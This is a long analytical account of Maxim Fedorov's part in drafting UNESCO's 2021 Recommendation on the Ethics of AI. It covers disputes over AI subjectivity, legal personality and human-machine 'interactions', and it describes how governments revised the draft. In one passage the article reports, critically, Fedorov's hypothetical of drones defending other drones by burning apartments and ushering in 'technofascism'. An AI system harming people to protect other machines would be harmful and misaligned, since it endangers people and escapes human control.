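# Maxim Fedorov and the drafting of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

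## How UNESCO came to write the Recommendation and how Fedorov joined, 2019 to March 2020

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of principles and policy advice that the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It is not legally binding. In March 2020, UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed the 24 specialists of the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG), which wrote the first draft before governments negotiated the text. One of them was Maxim Fedorov, a computational chemist and physicist at Skoltech, a research university in Moscow. He described some of the group's disputes in an interview in mid-2020, while the group was still drafting.

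### What a UNESCO recommendation is

Under UNESCO's rules, a recommendation is a text in which the General Conference, the meeting of all member states every two years, "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question". It invites the states to apply those norms through legislation or other means, in keeping with their constitutions. Unlike a treaty, which places duties under international law on the states that ratify it, a recommendation is not ratified, and a government can ignore it without breaking the law.

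UNESCO can ask states to report on the measures they have taken, and generally does so every four years, according to its *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document for the AHEG. It hoped to use the reports to find good practices, gaps and new risks. Some people at the time missed the distinction between a recommendation and a law. When the Brazilian roboticist Edson Prestes joined the AHEG, IEEE RAS's notice, *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, described his task as preparing a text for "an international law".

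In the mid-2020 interview, which Fedorov and Tolstukhina conducted for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, Fedorov agreed that the recommendations would become the basis for regulatory standards, even though they would have no legal force. He thought it important to get involved early, because a phrase in one international document can serve as a reference point for the next.

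Experts and governments take turns working on a UNESCO recommendation. The steps for the AI text are listed below, with the dates for the consultation and the second draft as UNESCO planned them in April 2020.

| Step | Who acts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary study | UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science | 2018–2019 |
| Mandate | General Conference | November 2019 |
| First draft | AHEG | March–May 2020 |
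| Consultation | Governments, companies, civil society, the public | May–July 2020 |
| Second draft, then comments from states | AHEG, UNESCO's secretariat, member states | From September 2020 |
| Negotiation | Technical and legal experts from governments | April and June 2021 |
| Adoption | General Conference | November 2021 |

The Director-General picked the experts on the AHEG, while member states designated those who negotiated the text in 2021. UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021) calls the negotiators' group a special committee. The negotiators worked from the AHEG's draft, according to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), but could change it. AHEG members could therefore shape the starting text, but membership gave them no vote on the final one.

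### The preliminary study and the mandate

The idea came from UNESCO's own advisory bodies. The World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of independent experts, had worked on new technologies since its first session in Oslo in 1999 and published a report on the ethics of robotics in 2017. In August 2018 it received a request for a preliminary study on AI. Azoulay later dated the initiative to that year. According to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), when she presented the finished Recommendation in 2021, she recalled that many had thought it would be "extremely hard if not impossible" for 193 states to find common ground.

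An extended working group of COMEST finished the study in 2019. It defined AI as machines that can imitate certain features of human intelligence, such as perception, learning, reasoning and language. It said the central ethical questions lay in UNESCO's own fields of culture, education, science and communication, and it also raised peace, sustainability, gender equality and Africa's particular difficulties. Its list of generic principles, drawn from existing conventions and literature, included human rights, autonomy, transparency, explainability, accountability, democracy and human flourishing.

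Governments debated the study in Paris on 21 November 2019, in the General Conference commission that deals with the social and human sciences, during the conference's 40th session. Skoltech's *Maxim Fedorov Takes Part in a Debate on the Ethics of AI* reports that 44 member states spoke, along with two observers, the Holy See and a Catholic organisation that cooperates with UNESCO. The United States, which was not a member of UNESCO at the time, did not speak. All the speakers supported a UNESCO instrument on AI ethics. They wanted civil society in the consultations, attention to developing countries so that AI would not widen inequality, an approach grounded in human rights, and consistency with the existing work of other international bodies.

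Russia was one of the 44. Mikhail Kotyukov, the Minister of Science and Higher Education, led its delegation to the session, and the Minister of Culture and a deputy foreign minister were also members. Fedorov and Skoltech's president, Alexander Kuleshov, came as technical experts on AI. Fedorov took part in the debate on 21 November, but Skoltech summarised the delegates' common positions and did not quote him.

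The General Conference then adopted 40 C/Resolution 37, instructing the Director-General to prepare a recommendation and submit it at the next session, in 2021, which left about two years for the work. Because the resolution settled the form of the text before drafting began, the AHEG never had to decide whether the text should be binding.

### Fedorov's career to 2020

Fedorov came to AI policy from the natural sciences. He holds a Russian candidate's degree (roughly a PhD) in physics and mathematics and a higher doctorate in chemistry, according to Startup Village's *Maksim Fedorov*, a conference biography. Much of his research concerns liquids and how molecules behave in them. Exaly's *Maxim V Fedorov* lists a long 2015 article in *Chemical Reviews* on the thermodynamics of solvation, the change in energy when a molecule dissolves. Calculating such quantities helps chemists predict how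 a possible drug will behave before anyone makes it. Other papers describe simulations of how particles move in ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at moderate temperatures.

This kind of chemistry needs large computers, and Fedorov's jobs combined the two. He led a group at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, then held a chair in physics at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Scientific Computing World reported that he was one of five scientists and engineers whose bid won funding for ARCHIE, a supercomputer for five Scottish universities to share. He also directed the centre at Strathclyde that housed it. At Skoltech he ran the centre for computational and data-intensive science, and in 2020 he became vice-president for artificial intelligence and mathematical modelling. Skoltech's *As science develops, so does my scientific career* traces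 his interest in the subject to a course on processing biomedical images more than twenty years earlier.

Fedorov's background shows in how he talks about AI. Skoltech quoted him on a page about its AI strategy. He described AI trained on data as a closed system that sorts and analyses what people already know and can accumulate errors in the process. He would not let such a system grade new knowledge, and gave the example of Copernicus, who contradicted Ptolemy's established astronomy.

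By 2020 he had a second career in committees, although Skoltech did not date every post on its list:

- He was a member of the Council of Europe's expert group on AI and a Russian expert for the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies that had issued its own AI principles in 2019.
- He worked on technical standards in two groups of the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies. One dealt with trustworthiness and the other with computational methods.
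- At home he led the trustworthiness group of Technical Committee 164, which handles AI standards in Russia.

Skoltech also said he had represented Russia at two high-level conferences on AI: a ministerial meeting in Helsinki and UNESCO's 2019 conference in Beijing on AI in education. The Beijing meeting produced the Beijing Consensus, a statement of goals for AI in schooling up to 2030. Fedorov considered it a useful precedent and told Tolstukhina that Russia could refer to it in later negotiations. He had dealt with UNESCO on AI at least twice before the AHEG existed, both times on Russia's behalf.

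### The Russian AI committee for UNESCO

Early in 2020 Russia's national commission for UNESCO, which links Russian institutions to the organisation, created a Committee for Artificial Intelligence (here the Russian AI committee for UNESCO) to follow the drafting. Kuleshov chaired it and Fedorov became its executive secretary. The committee held its founding meeting at the Foreign Ministry. Skoltech (2020) described it as "a mouthpiece for the Russian expert community" in the 4 March notice that announced Fedorov's place on the AHEG. The committee's members discussed how to overcome differences in how countries understand AI ethics, and Fedorov told them that "polarity should give way to international interaction".

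The timing was good for Russia, and Fedorov thought so too. He said in the interview that the committee had helped to define the main areas of focus for "our working group". If he meant the AHEG, he was claiming a lot, since 23 other people from all regions also had a say in that group's agenda. No UNESCO document on the group's tasks mentions the committee. He may have meant only that the committee gave him a worked-out Russian position to bring with him, which is easier to accept.

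Some of that work was public before the AHEG met. On 20 February 2020, Digital Russia carried an article by Fedorov, Kuleshov, A. G. Ignatiev, Anna Abramova and G. B. Marshalko titled, in translation, "Current tasks of international cooperation in the development and regulation of artificial intelligence". The committee's chairman and its executive secretary were therefore writing together on international regulation two weeks before Skoltech announced the appointment. Abramova is an economist who directs the AI centre at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university. The centre lists the international regulation of AI among her subjects. Kuleshov, Ignatiev, Abramova and Marshalko also wrote a conference paper that year without Fedorov, *Addressing AI ethics through codification*, which MGIMO lists among its research. Its title suggests the same interest in agreed written rules.

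Fedorov was in the audience on 15 January 2020 when President Putin addressed both chambers of parliament. He told Skoltech (2020) afterwards that it was good to hear the leadership encourage research and international collaboration in AI.

### The expert group and Fedorov's place in it

Azoulay chose the 24 members from all regions of the world and several disciplines. Their term was 24 months, according to *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* (Burger, 2020). The chair, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, also sat on COMEST, the body behind the preliminary study. Besides Prestes, the members included Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who had run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation.

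UNESCO had planned for the group to meet in person at least once, but the pandemic moved the first phase online. According to UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the members worked from the end of March to the beginning of May and held their main discussions from 20 to 24 April.

UNESCO's secretariat suggested three foundational values to the experts: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It also passed on fifteen principles that a UN round table had provisionally agreed on, and warned that they could conflict. For instance, a larger dataset may make a system less biased but intrude further on privacy. The secretariat told the experts that an authoritative definition of AI was not their job. It also observed that some societies grant agency to nature, citing the Whanganui River, which New Zealand made a legal entity with rights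 and duties in 2017. The remark concerned the environment, but the experts later argued about whether a machine could have comparable standing.

According to the working document, the AHEG was independent in deciding the content and structure of the draft, and each member was to "apply his/her own expertise". UNESCO's description of the group's tasks did not specify whether members served in a personal capacity or could take instructions from a government. The Council of Europe was more explicit about its own AI committee, the CAHAI. *CAHAI Composition* (2021) stated that governments had designated the committee's main members.

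Fedorov's university, Skoltech, was inconsistent about whom he represented. Its March notice said he represented "the Russian professional community". Its report on the April discussions (Skoltech, 2020) repeated that phrase, a paragraph after introducing the group as 24 independent experts. Its AI strategy page, however, calls him "the representative of the Russian Federation" for the preparation of the Recommendation. The announcements about other members did not say that they represented a state or a professional community. India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel* introduced Gill as "a national of India" and then described his posts, and the notices for Prestes and Ruttkamp-Bloem focused on their universities and professional roles.

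University publicity is weak evidence of a legal status, and Skoltech had reason to make the post sound important. Fedorov's own words in the interview are stronger evidence, and there he spoke of the AHEG as if its members were countries. "We were the only country", he said, to insist on a scientific basis for decisions on AI ethics. He also referred to colleagues as representatives of other countries and to a "group of states" that favoured a position he opposed. He may have been using shorthand, but he used it consistently, and he was also executive secretary of a committee under a state commission at the time. None of this shows that the Russian government instructed him. Most likely, UNESCO appointed him as an independent expert and he understood the work as putting a Russian case.

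That reading affects how far to trust Fedorov's account of the other members. When he attributes a view to a country, he may be describing the view of one expert from that country who had no mandate from its government. The chair, Ruttkamp-Bloem, gave little to check his account against. She told Burger, in an article of 30 June 2020, that she was not yet free to say which issues the group was considering. Skoltech lists the Russian version of Fedorov's interview as published the same day.

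## What Fedorov reported from the expert group, April to December 2020

When Fedorov gave his interview, the AHEG had completed a first draft but not yet revised it, so he could describe only the first round of discussion. His account does not cover anything the experts added in August or September.

### The drafting calendar

UNESCO's secretariat issued a working document for the experts on 10 April 2020. Much of it was tables of principles and policy ideas from existing guidelines, which the experts could rework or set aside. Skoltech's summary of their online discussions later that month lists low-income countries, future generations, the environment, gender and inequality among the topics. It mentions no dispute about the status of machines. The experts' work resulted in UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May.

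The public consultation started a month late and ran from June to August, according to the cover note of UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). An online questionnaire drew more than 800 responses, regional meetings involved more than 500 people, and partner organisations held workshops for about 500 more. Together, the questionnaire, meetings and workshops produced over 50,000 comments. The experts began revising the draft in August and held their second meeting online from 31 August to 4 September, as IFACCA's *UNESCO’s expert group revises the draft text of the Recommendation* (2020) announced.

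The revised text is dated 7 September. UNESCO titled it the "first draft", although it was the second complete text the group had written.

Fedorov published two articles that November with Yury Tsvetkov, Skoltech's expert on the international regulation of AI. Skoltech lists them under Russian titles, which translate as "Ethical questions of AI technologies: how to avoid the fate of the Tower of Babel" (11 November) and "The ethics of artificial intelligence in the work of UNESCO" (18 November). The Russian International Affairs Council published the second.

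### The "quasi-member of society"

When Fedorov and Tolstukhina discussed in the interview whether countries understood AI ethics differently, Fedorov said the group had "heated discussions". His first example was what he calls the subjectivity of AI, meaning the treatment of an AI system as a subject with a self, rights or standing of its own. He said the "group of states" he opposed promoted the idea and wanted to describe AI as a "quasi-member of society", which he understood as an attempt to give robots rights. He was glad to report that "we" had removed all such inserts from the group's agenda, and added that most countries opposed the subjectivity of AI. If so, removing the phrase may have taken little persuasion.

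The phrase has a possible source in JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), a code of conduct for the society's researchers. Its ninth article requires AI to follow the same rules as the researchers "in order to become a member or a quasi-member of society". UNESCO's secretariat put the code on the experts' reading list in April, in a section for member states' sources. It was listed under Japan, beside the Japanese government's principles of "human-centric" AI. An expert could have found the phrase through this list, and a reader of the list could have mistaken the society's view for the government's. But Fedorov did not cite the code, and none of the three 2020 texts connects it with the dispute.

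If the phrase did come from this code, Fedorov read it harshly. The ninth article sets a condition that AI would have to meet and grants it no rights. Elsewhere, the code has JSAI members acknowledge their responsibility for controlling AI and requires them to verify the effects of what they build. Matsuo (2017), who chaired the society's ethics committee, compared the ninth article to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He said the committee meant the article to start a discussion, including about what it means to be a member of society.

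A search of the three 2020 texts for the disputed words gives the following.

| Term | April working document | May text | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "quasi" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "member(s) of society" | Absent | Absent | Once, meaning people who use AI |
| "relationship" | Among people, or between people and animals or the environment | Absent | Mainly among people; once with the environment |
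| "interaction" | Used for people and AI | Used for people and AI | Used for people and AI, and for people and robots |
| Legal "personality" | Absent | States should not give it to AI | States should not give it to AI |

These texts are consistent with Fedorov's report of the outcome. The drafts do not attribute wording to individual experts, so they do not show whether anyone proposed "quasi-member", who proposed it or who had it removed. The "inserts" he mentioned may have been proposals that never reached a complete text.

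Besides leaving out a phrase, the experts advised governments in the May text not to delegate responsibility to an AI system or give one legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. They also wanted responsibility always to be traceable to a human being or an "existing legal entity", which rules out a new kind of legal person. In the interview, which appeared about six weeks later, Fedorov did not mention the clause, although it was the best evidence that his side had prevailed.

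The experts could also find the idea in UNESCO's April document, without Fedorov raising it. The document quoted a 2017 principle from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation, that machines should keep "the legal status of tools". It also quoted a statement from COMEST's 2017 robotics report that dignity belongs to human beings and not to robots. The document gave less space to the opposing view. The secretariat cited a review of 84 sets of AI guidelines, which had found disagreement over whether AI should be held accountable "in a human-like manner" or whether only the people behind it should ever be held accountable.

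In the September text, the experts added "non-humans" to a sentence about harmonious coexistence, which in May had named only humans and the natural environment. The addition might have worried Fedorov, but the experts probably meant animals, since two paragraphs earlier they wrote of the connections among "all living creatures".

### From "relationships" to "interactions"

Fedorov said the group had also discussed the blurred border between AI and people, which he wanted to define very clearly. The group then argued over the term "human-AI relationships". He objected that it implied every kind of relationship people can have with one another. He said "we suggested" replacing it with "interactions", and that some foreign colleagues resisted, but "in the end, we managed to sort it out".

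Fedorov told Tolstukhina that sex dolls had become so advanced that he feared some countries might next legalise marriage to them, and that people would then ask for church weddings. He wanted to prohibit all of this before the ideas could spread. He blamed big money, corporate interests and "a different system of values and culture", and said the supporters included several Asian countries with a tradition of humanising inanimate objects. He gave Japan as an example, citing its worship of mountain, tree and home spirits. He granted that the tradition teaches respect for the environment, but insisted that a person and a tree have different rights.

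These remarks are weak evidence about Japan's position, because Fedorov quoted no Japanese expert or official and did not show that the religious tradition he described had led to the policy. Matsuo gave a different cultural explanation for his society's ninth article. He said that cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, both about friendly robots, had made it easy for people in Japan to imagine AI as a member of society. Japan's government paid for the working document and supported the drafting that followed, and the experts it helped to fund rejected legal personality for AI in their first text.

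Fedorov's preferred term, "interaction", prevailed, but it may have been the default from the start. The OECD principles that UNESCO quoted in April already referred to people's "interactions with AI systems". In May the experts wrote "interaction" throughout and never "relationship". So "human-AI relationships" may have come up only in discussion or in a member's proposal, and the resistance Fedorov described does not appear in the texts.

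The September text distinguishes interactions with robots from relationships between people, much as Fedorov wanted. UNESCO's experts asked governments for guidelines on "human-robot interactions and their impact on human-human relationships". The next paragraph is less clear, because the experts wanted human-robot interactions to respect "diversity in relationships" but did not specify whose relationships they meant.

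They also made three changes that bear on the border between people and machines:

- Governments should protect people's right to find out easily whether they are dealing with a living being or with an AI system that imitates one.
- Governments should raise awareness of anthropomorphization, the habit of treating AI as if it were human, "including in the language used to mention them".
- In May, the experts had accepted that humans might sometimes "share control" with AI systems. In September they wrote that humans might have to "rely on" them.

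Fedorov would have welcomed all three changes. He may have argued for them in August, but the experts also had 50,000 public comments to work through, and any of the changes could have come from those.

His objection to the word "relationship" has some merit, because it can suggest that both parties care. But the word can also describe a one-sided attachment, such as a lonely person's to a chatbot, and then it implies nothing about the machine's rights. People may form such attachments whatever the term used. In both drafts, the experts recognised this practical problem and asked for research into the effects of long-term interaction with AI.

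### Fedorov's case against the subjectivity of AI

Fedorov's argument starts from the premise that AI is a tool and a branch of information technology, made up of structured code and hardware. He said that technologies have no "I", and he blamed journalists and others without technical training for portraying AI as a being, whether a Terminator or a kindly superhuman. He thought strong AI, meaning AI with general, human-like intelligence, was at least decades away.

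That is a good reason to doubt that the AI of 2020 could be wronged. It does not settle the legal question, because the law has never required a legal person to have a self. A company has no inner life, and neither does the New Zealand river that the secretariat had mentioned to the experts. Legislators create legal persons because it is useful, and someone who agrees with Fedorov about code and hardware could still think legal personhood would be useful for AI.

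Fedorov expected robot subjectivity to benefit mainly manufacturers. When Tolstukhina asked whether its supporters were trying to avoid responsibility, he answered "Absolutely". He imagined a computer that has rights and causes damage. Someone would punish it by pulling the plug or formatting the hard drive, its creator would keep the profit, and the damage would become "someone else's problem".

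This is the strongest part of his case. A machine with no property cannot compensate anyone, and deleting it does little to deter the people who built it. A manufacturer might set up an AI system as a separate legal person with no money and leave victims to sue it. Company law shows that this danger is real, since shareholders can normally lose only what they invested.

Company law also shows that the result is avoidable, because lawmakers can grant legal personality without limiting liability. In Scotland, a partnership is a legal person, but the partners are still liable for its debts. A company director who commits fraud can also be sued personally. Legal personality for AI would free manufacturers only if lawmakers also limited the manufacturers' liability.

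The European Parliament had considered something similar in a February 2017 resolution on civil law and robotics. It asked the European Commission to look at a possible long-term status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them responsible for repairing the damage they cause. Other options on the list were compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who contributed to the fund. This limited liability is close to what Fedorov feared, but it would not require making the robot a person. In 2018 more than 150 specialists objected to the proposed status in an open letter. One of their arguments was that a company is a poor model for a robot because it has human beings behind it to represent and direct it.

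The AHEG already had a distinction between causal responsibility and liability, which UNESCO's secretariat had drawn from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Under this distinction, a self-driving car's software can cause a crash and the manufacturer can still have to pay. The experts took that position in May when they wrote that liability for decisions based on an AI system should always "ultimately be attributable to AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use the system.

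Fedorov expected that giving AI any rights would lead to many more. He predicted that people would start to say we should educate AI and not hurt it, and he insisted that speakers at high-level conferences were already saying this, though he named none. He foresaw "a sort of juvenile justice for AI". Existing law only partly supports this prediction. Companies can own property and sue, but they cannot marry or vote, so having some rights does not mean getting all the others. But companies have gained rights over time, including protection for political speech in the United States. A narrow legal status for AI could expand in the same way, and Fedorov was reasonable to worry about the first step.

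He then said that robots would defend one another's rights, and that a drone might burn down someone's apartment to protect another drone. He said the outcome would be a "techno-racist regime" controlled by a group of people, or "technofascism", so inhumane that every earlier atrocity "would pale in comparison".

This is hard to reconcile with his starting point, because a drone that is only a tool has no cause of its own to defend, and whoever programmed or sent it is an arsonist. The prediction makes more sense as a warning about people who use the supposed rights of machines to protect themselves, and his mention of a controlling group suggests that he meant this. But then the danger lies in who controls the machines, and a small group could rule through drones that have no rights. The experts addressed concentrated power separately in May, asking governments to prevent monopolies in AI.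 Fedorov gave no evidence for the scale of the catastrophe he predicted.

His opponents have a practical argument and a moral one. The practical argument is that several companies may have contributed to an AI system, and a victim may be unable to prove which of them was at fault. If the system were a legal person with compulsory insurance, the victim would have one party to sue. Fedorov's side has the better case on liability, because lawmakers could give victims the same help by making manufacturers or operators carry insurance and pay regardless of fault, without the risks of creating a new legal person.

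Fedorov has more difficulty with the moral argument that people might owe something to an AI system if it could one day suffer. The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of AI principles that the secretariat quoted to the experts, calls for AI to serve the well-being of "all sentient beings", though the quoted principle does not count AI among them. In May the experts wrote that AI could in the long term challenge humans' "special sense of experience and consciousness", but that "this is not yet the case". In September they replaced "consciousness" with "agency" and removed the statement that this was not yet the case. Fedorov's points about profit and blame do not address the moral argument, because they concern how people would misuse a machine's rights, not whether it could deserve any. His only answer is that such a machine is too remote to discuss, and that discussing it distracts from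 real threats.

### A scientific basis for ethical decisions

Fedorov also complained about how the group argued. By his account, only Russia insisted on a scientific basis, while most representatives of other countries relied on their own, often subjective, opinions. He acknowledged that the members were highly qualified, but said that discussions "often devolve to the lay level" as a result. He wanted the group to use strict logic, models and experiments. He argued that computers could run millions of scenarios at low cost, and that the experts should draw conclusions only after that.

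This is unsurprising from a scientist who had spent his career on simulations, and part of it is sensible. A model could estimate how often a liability rule would leave victims without compensation, but someone would still have to decide how much that matters compared with, say, slower innovation. Fedorov also criticised others for offering opinions without models or experiments, yet he cited neither for his own prediction of technofascism.

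The drafts do not show whether Russia was really alone. The idea had already come up at UNESCO in 2017, when COMEST called for scientific evaluation of how social robots affect human relationships in medicine and education. The secretariat quoted that passage to the experts in April 2020.

The second draft did give science more weight. In May the experts required an AI method to suit its context. By September, UNESCO's text also required it to have "rigorous scientific foundations" and called for future developments in AI to be based on "rigorous scientific research". UNESCO also added a paragraph asking governments to encourage scientists to check that conclusions from data-driven methods are sound, especially in fields that have traditionally relied on models. Computational chemistry is such a field, and Fedorov has made a similar point about AI trained on data accumulating errors.

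Most of the new wording covers how people build and use AI, whereas Fedorov had asked for a scientific basis for the ethical decisions themselves. The experts came closest to that with a promised method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems, which was to draw on rigorous research. Elsewhere they asked that AI be guided by "both sound scientific research as well as ethical analysis and evaluation". The timing is consistent with Fedorov pressing the point over the summer, but scientists who answered the public consultation could have asked for the same thing.

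## How governments changed the draft in 2021 and what survived of Fedorov's aims

UNESCO sent the experts' September 2020 draft to its member states and asked for written comments by 31 December. Forty-eight states and two observers replied. The secretariat worked their proposals into the text in January and February 2021, and in March UNESCO sent the revised draft to every member state for negotiation. By the end of June, governments had changed most of the experts' paragraphs. They kept the advice against legal personality for AI, the clause closest to Fedorov's aims, and several of their changes also suited him.

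### The negotiations, April to June 2021

The special committee of government experts met online from 26 to 30 April and again from 21 to 25 June. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), about 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The observers included two states outside UNESCO, the Holy See and the United States. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the meeting, and Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was its rapporteur.

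The delegates covered only a small part of the text in April. They had agreed to discuss only amendments that were very important to a country, dealt with substance and would not weaken an already non-binding text. Between the April and June sessions, a working group open to all states met on 12 days for more than 40 hours in total. About 130 experts from 70 countries went through over 300 amendments to paragraphs 26 to 134, which contain nearly everything on responsibility, human-like machines and science. The group could not take decisions, so the full committee approved the paragraphs one by one in June, when some states reopened questions.

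Some delegates worried that a text on ethics could weaken human rights law if governments treated ethical values as a substitute for legal duties. The chair of the AHEG assured them that the experts had no such intention. This was the only contribution from a member of the expert group that UNESCO's rapporteur recorded. The delegates still insisted on putting human rights law first. The experts had written in the preamble that ethical values can "powerfully shape" legal norms, and the delegates toned this down to "help develop and implement".

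Governments also argued over the list of prohibited grounds for discrimination. The experts had included sexual orientation and gender identity. The agreed list has neither, although it ends with "any other grounds".

### What Russia asked for

UNESCO's rapporteur noted Russian requests, concerns or reservations on nine points.

| Russia's position | Place in the text | What the other states did |
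|---|---|---|
| Add that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis" | Opening clause 2 | Agreed |
| Refer to domestic law in the advice on open data (with Iran) | Paragraph 75 | Refused |
| Delete the "precedence" of human rights (with Iran), and delete local customs and religious traditions | Paragraph 65 | Refused |
| Replace "gender diversity" with "gender equality", or add boys and men | Paragraph 92 | Refused |
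| Name minority languages in the advice on teaching AI ethics | Paragraph 106 | Kept "local languages, including indigenous languages" |
| Offer UNESCO's assessments of ethical impact and readiness only on request, and put less weight on evaluation | Paragraphs 49, 58, 131 and 132 | Declined to discuss new amendments |
| Concern that whistle-blower protection has no meaning in Russian law (Iran had the same concern) | Paragraph 43 | Kept the protection |
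| Reservation that it was too early to write about developing AI norms | Preamble | Kept the sentence |
| Reservation that parts of the text on the role of business would be hard to carry out | Opening clause 3 | Kept the text |

Russia's one clear success changed little, because several states thought the text already implied that the Recommendation was voluntary. On most other points, the Russian delegation defended the freedom of national governments or resisted UNESCO's role in evaluating them.

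Fedorov had agreed in 2020 that the Recommendation would become a basis for regulatory standards. A year later, however, one of the Russian delegates' reservations concerned a sentence about ethical standards helping to develop AI-related norms. They objected to it because states had not yet adopted any such standards.

None of the nine points concerned the status of machines or how people deal with them. This is only weak evidence that Russia had lost interest in the subject, because the rapporteur mainly named states that wanted a concern on record, and a delegation that liked a clause had no reason to ask to be named.

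### Legal personality and responsibility

The experts' advice against giving AI systems legal personality survived the negotiations unchanged. The words "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves" appear in paragraph 68 of UNESCO's September 2020 draft, of the *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the committee finished on 25 June, and of the adopted *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

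The working group discussed the clause, and UNESCO's rapporteur reported "a strong consensus" for keeping it. Japan commented that it was important not to rule out discussing legal personality for AI, because there was no international consensus on it and it might become relevant. These statements are compatible, because states can accept a clause in a voluntary text without agreeing that no machine should ever have legal standing.

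Japan's comment is the best support so far for Fedorov's claim that Japan was more open than others to treating AI as a subject. But he had spoken of attempts to give robots rights, while Japan's delegates accepted the clause and asked only to keep a question open.

On responsibility, the experts had already given Fedorov most of what he wanted, and governments made the wording more specific:

- **Who can be responsible (paragraph 35).** The experts wrote that it must always be possible to trace responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Governments kept those words, made it the job of member states to ensure this, and extended it to cases where someone seeks a remedy.
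- **When people rely on AI (paragraph 36).** The experts wrote that humans sometimes "would have to rely on" AI systems. Governments changed this to "would choose to rely on". They added that people should not normally leave life-and-death decisions to AI. They kept the experts' statement that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility.
- **Who is liable (paragraph 42).** The experts placed liability on "AI actors", the people and organisations involved with a system. Governments added "corresponding to their role in the life cycle of the AI system".

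The addition on liability could help or hurt the victims Fedorov had in mind. It is fair for a company that trained a model and a hospital that misused it to answer for different things. But Fedorov's main fear was that manufacturers would escape blame. A manufacturer can now argue that its role was small, and the definition of AI actors even includes end-users. Governments did not say how to divide liability among several actors, and they added "where necessary" to the experts' advice to introduce liability rules, which weakened it.

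### Human-like machines

The experts' draft already used Fedorov's preferred word, "interactions", and governments kept it. They changed other wording related to the boundary between people and machines. The table gives the paragraph numbers of the June 2021 text, which are the same in the adopted text.

| Paragraph | Experts, September 2020 | Governments, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI systems are "technological systems" | AI systems are "systems" |
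| 24 | Coexistence of "humans, non-humans, and the natural environment" | Coexistence of "humans, other living beings and the natural environment" |
| 40, 52 and 68 | The "behaviour" of algorithms and AI systems | Their "functioning" |
| 126 (formerly 124) | Human-robot interactions should respect "diversity in relationships" | They should respect "diversity" |
| 127 (formerly 125) | Users have a right to identify AI that imitates a living being | Users can identify it and "can effectively refuse such interaction" |
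| 128 (formerly 126) | States should raise awareness of treating AI as human | They should also cover technologies that "recognize and mimic human emotions" |

Most of these changes fit Fedorov's view that AI is a tool. A machine could count as a "non-human" but not as a living being. "Functioning" describes equipment, while "behaviour" can suggest an agent with its own purposes. Governments also removed the one phrase by which the experts might have meant relationships between people and robots.

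The delegates may not have shared his reasons. They may have replaced "behaviour" only because the new word was clearer. Some may have disliked "diversity in relationships" because they took it to mean sexual orientation, references to which governments removed elsewhere. UNESCO's rapporteur explained only the change to paragraph 2. The delegates had disagreed over whether AI systems were technological or "socio-technological", and they dropped the adjective to cover the widest range of systems. Fedorov lost little from this change, because they kept a description of AI systems as "information-processing technologies" in the same paragraph.

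Governments also went further than the experts on manipulation. In paragraph 125 they called for special attention to the use of AI to "manipulate and abuse human cognitive biases". In paragraph 126 they raised the ethics of brain-computer interfaces, which link a person's nervous system to a machine. These devices physically blur the border between AI and people, and Fedorov had worried about that border blurring.

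Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights online, reviewed the draft at the end of April. *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) listed guidance on human-robot interactions among "more peripheral issues", alongside AI in museums. The group feared that more important advice, such as that on human oversight, would get lost among roughly 100 recommendations.

### Scientific evidence

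Governments kept the experts' September 2020 requirement that any AI method have "rigorous scientific foundations" (paragraph 26), but they raised the standard slightly elsewhere. In paragraph 110 they asked for "rigorous and independent scientific research", where the experts had asked only for rigour. For AI in health care, they replaced "scientifically and medically sound" with "scientifically and medically proven" (paragraph 122), which is a stricter test if regulators take it literally.

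Fedorov had asked for a scientific basis for ethical decisions. The experts had come closest to meeting this request with the promised method for assessing ethical impact (paragraph 131). Governments kept the method's link to scientific research and added that it should also be "grounded in international human rights law". They did not adopt Fedorov's idea of running computer simulations first.

Russia's delegates objected that the section on monitoring put too much emphasis on evaluation, which they did not consider UNESCO's job, and that such a long section was premature. Fedorov could have agreed with them and still wanted scientific methods, since the dispute was over what UNESCO should do, but Russia's recorded position did not advance his request.

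Governments made UNESCO's role less intrusive. They limited its help with the assessments to "interested Member States" and dropped the experts' plan to publish a comparative index of countries' AI ethics policies.

### Social scoring and mass surveillance

The changes that matter to Fedorov's aims are small compared with some of the others. Governments added at the end of paragraph 26 that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their conduct and treating them better or worse according to the score. The experts' September 2020 draft had no such sentence.

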